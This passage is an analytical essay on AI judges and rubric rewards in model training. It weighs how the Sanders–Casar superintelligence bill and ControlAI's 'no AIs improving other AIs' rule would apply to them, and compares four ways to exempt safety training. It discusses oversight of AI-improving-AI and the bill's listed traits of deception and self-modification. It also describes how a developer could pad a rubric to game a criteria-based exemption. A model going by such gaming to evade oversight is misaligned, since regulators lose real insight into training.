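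In the fever rubric, the two safety criteria carry 1.9 of the 2.9 points, or 66%. If replies meet each criterion half the time, the safety criteria account for 76% of the variance in scores. Once every reply sends the parent to a doctor and avoids the pitfall, they account for none of it. The update then depends only on whether a reply explains the risk and offers tips on keeping the baby comfortable. So the same rubric can train caution early on and completeness later.

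The grading criteria may also change. *DR Tulu* adds criteria at every training step, and DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles each time it judges. Shan and Shao warn that when criteria and policy change together, the criteria can drift and the two can reinforce each other's errors. Someone who approved a rubric before training would not have seen the criteria that shaped the final model.

A developer that logs every criterion, verdict and pass rate could still work out fairly well what its rewards were about. Outsiders usually can't, because developers seldom publish that much detail.

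### Rules against AI that improves AI

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not become law. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released earlier that month, used a lower threshold that covered any system that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. If the bill had kept that wording, a model one short round of judge-based training away from matching human performance might already have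 counted as superintelligence.

For AI judges, the bill's ban on superintelligence itself matters less than its ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The first, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI for what tomorrow's AI might do* (2026), is the ability to automate AI research and development or to speed it up greatly. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company.

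This article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues against the bill. It objects that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, and that by the sponsors' own account the bill would outlaw current frontier models. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cites the evaluation group METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research and development. It is debatable whether a doubling is a great acceleration, but the word "automate" doesn't require a minimum speedup.

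Whether a judge has the first trait depends on how the trait is interpreted. A judge replaces human labellers, and labelling is one step in developing a model. If automating one step is enough, the 8-billion-parameter judge in *DR Tulu* has the banned trait, and so did Anthropic's feedback model in 2022. If a system must automate the whole process, a small judge that only grades answers doesn't qualify, though a frontier model serving as a judge may qualify because of its other abilities. On either reading, it doesn't matter whether the judge grades harm or proofs, because the trait concerns what a system can do, not what it is used for.

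When a model judges its own answers during training, as DeepSeek-V4 does, it is also unclear whether the model has the trait of modifying its own functions. The model supplies the scores, but a separate program calculates the update and changes the weights. A court could see this as the model modifying itself or as the developer modifying the model.

The bill's pause on advanced AI is narrower than its ban on precursor traits, which has no compute minimum in its reported wording. Stan reports that the pause covers systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations and lasts until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, far more than developers have used for models of this size. Most published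 rubric experiments would therefore fall outside the pause.

Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and Roll Call reports that he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. In November, he proposed a shorter bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement. When an interviewer asked how that would work, he pointed to the September bill, so the same uncertainty about a judge could apply to the November bill.

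*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI for preventing human extinction from AI, contains a more direct prohibition, "No AIs improving other AIs". It applies to "found systems", which are found through mathematical optimization rather than written by people as code. One reader objected that the rule would address few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. Someone on the plan's side replied that limiting the rule to found systems reduces its burden.

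A judge is a found system because its weights come from training. On a plain reading, using its scores to train another model is AI improving AI, whatever the scores measure. The preference model in ordinary RLHF is also a found system, even if people provided every label. A unit test written by a programmer is not a found system, but it is unclear whether a test written by a model is one, as with the checking programs in Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists.

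On this reading, the rule would restrict safety training more than capability training. Developers could still use handwritten checks to train models in mathematics and programming, where such checks work best, but they would lose the learned rewards they use to teach models to refuse harmful requests politely. Other measures in the plan, including licences for large models, could restrict capability training.

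LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this kind of failure governance misspecification, meaning that a rule, as officials interpret and enforce it, doesn't achieve its purpose. Its example is a rule against vehicles in a park, imagined by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. "Vehicle" is a proxy for a purpose the rule doesn't state, such as protecting pedestrians or keeping the air clean. An electric van is a problem for the first purpose but not the second. "AI that improves AI" is also a proxy. If the purpose is to stop an acceleration of AI research that people can't control, an AI judge that marks down insults is probably harmless, but one that picks the most promising research ideas is not.

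### Four ways to write an exemption

Reason, Stan and Roll Call mention no exemption in the bill for safety training. The comparison below is an analysis of how legislators might define one, not a summary of anyone's proposal. The test cases are a judge that labels responses for harmlessness, a grader of mathematical proofs, and a medical rubric with some safety criteria.

| Basis of the exemption | Harmlessness judge | Proof grader | Medical rubric |
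|---|---|---|---|
| Technique: all AI feedback | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Criteria: those about harm | Exempt | Not exempt | Depends on the required share |
| Declared purpose: safety | Exempt | Exempt if the developer calls it oversight research | Exempt if the developer calls it patient safety |
| Measured effect: safer, without a notable gain in capability | Probably exempt | Not exempt | Probably not exempt |

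An exemption for AI feedback as a technique would be the easiest to enforce, since an inspector can see from the code whether a model supplies the reward. But the spread of AI feedback has made such an exemption far more consequential. In 2022 it would have covered mainly harmlessness labels and a few experiments, while by late 2026 it would also cover rewards for proofs, coding agents, research reports and prose. Limiting it to constitutions wouldn't help much, because a developer can rewrite a rubric as a list of general principles for a narrow set of prompts.

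Harmlessness training would still be possible without any exemption. At a dollar each, people could replace the 182,831 labels in *Constitutional AI* for about $183,000, a small sum for a frontier developer. Replacing a judge that scores responses during training is much harder. Bhattarai and colleagues' judge graded 2,048 answers for each update, which would take a person about 34 hours at a minute per answer. Developers could instead train a preference model on human labels, as they did before 2022, but *A Narrow Path* seems to rule that out too.

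Basing the exemption on criteria gives sensible results for the harmlessness judge and the proof grader. For the medical rubric, somebody has to decide how much of the weight must go to safety. A developer could also meet any such requirement without changing the training. Suppose a proof grader's only criterion is correctness, with a score $r$ between 0 and 1, and the developer adds nine equally weighted safety criteria that every proof meets, such as containing no insults. The new reward is $r'=(r+9)/10$, and 90% of the weight now concerns safety. But GRPO's normalisation cancels out both the added 9 and the division by 10, so the advantages and the trained model are the same, apart from any effect the longer rubric has on the judge's scoring. A regulator could count only criteria on which responses differ, but those change during training, and the regulator would need the developer's logs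 to identify them.

Developers can declare whatever purpose they like. A harder problem is that they could sincerely describe capability training as safety work. DeepSeek's proof-writing model earned part of its reward for admitting faults in its own work, so a developer could honestly call similar training an honesty project. Anthropic's original motives would also cover a proof grader, since it helps supervise models on work that few people can check. Purpose is still worth recording, because a company that has to state it before training leaves evidence that investigators can compare with its internal documents.

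According to Reason, the bill's penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and Stan puts the maximum at 20 years in prison. A researcher who wants to make a model safer could still be reckless by ignoring signs that the training makes it much better at AI research. Good intentions would protect that researcher only if the exemption explicitly covered them.

A test of measured effect comes closest to what legislators presumably care about, and it would catch failures that the other tests miss. The medical rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* could have passed a test of criteria or purpose, but an effect test would have denied the training run an exemption because the run didn't make the model safer.

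But nobody can measure the effect until after training, when the system a ban is supposed to prevent already exists. A regulator could require a trial on a small model first, but that helps only if results on small models predict results on large ones. In *Constitutional AI*, for example, the benefit of reasoning before a judgment grew with model size. The measurements are also noisy. If two versions of a model each tend to get about half the questions right on a 1,000-question test, and their errors are independent, their scores can differ by more than 4 percentage points by chance. If each round of training may add up to 4 points unnoticed, five rounds may add 20, so the regulator would have to compare every version with a fixed starting point rather than with the previous version.

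A workable rule would probably combine these approaches, for example by requiring a review of the criteria before training and tests of the model afterwards. Even then, safety versus capability may be the wrong distinction. The first trait in the Sanders–Casar bill concerns AI research, not capability in general. A medical rubric makes a model more capable, but better advice about fevers does little to speed up AI development, so there is a good argument for not restricting it even if it doesn't count as safety training. The proof grader is a more serious case because mathematical reasoning helps in designing algorithms.

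A judge of safety research would be the hardest case to classify as safety or capability training. The best model in *TASTE* correctly predicted researchers' preferences between safety proposals only 60% of the time. Suppose a later model gets 90% right and a developer uses it to train an agent that proposes safety experiments. The judge's criteria and declared purpose would both concern safety, but it would also automate part of AI research, and the agent it trained might be just as good at proposing experiments that make models more capable.
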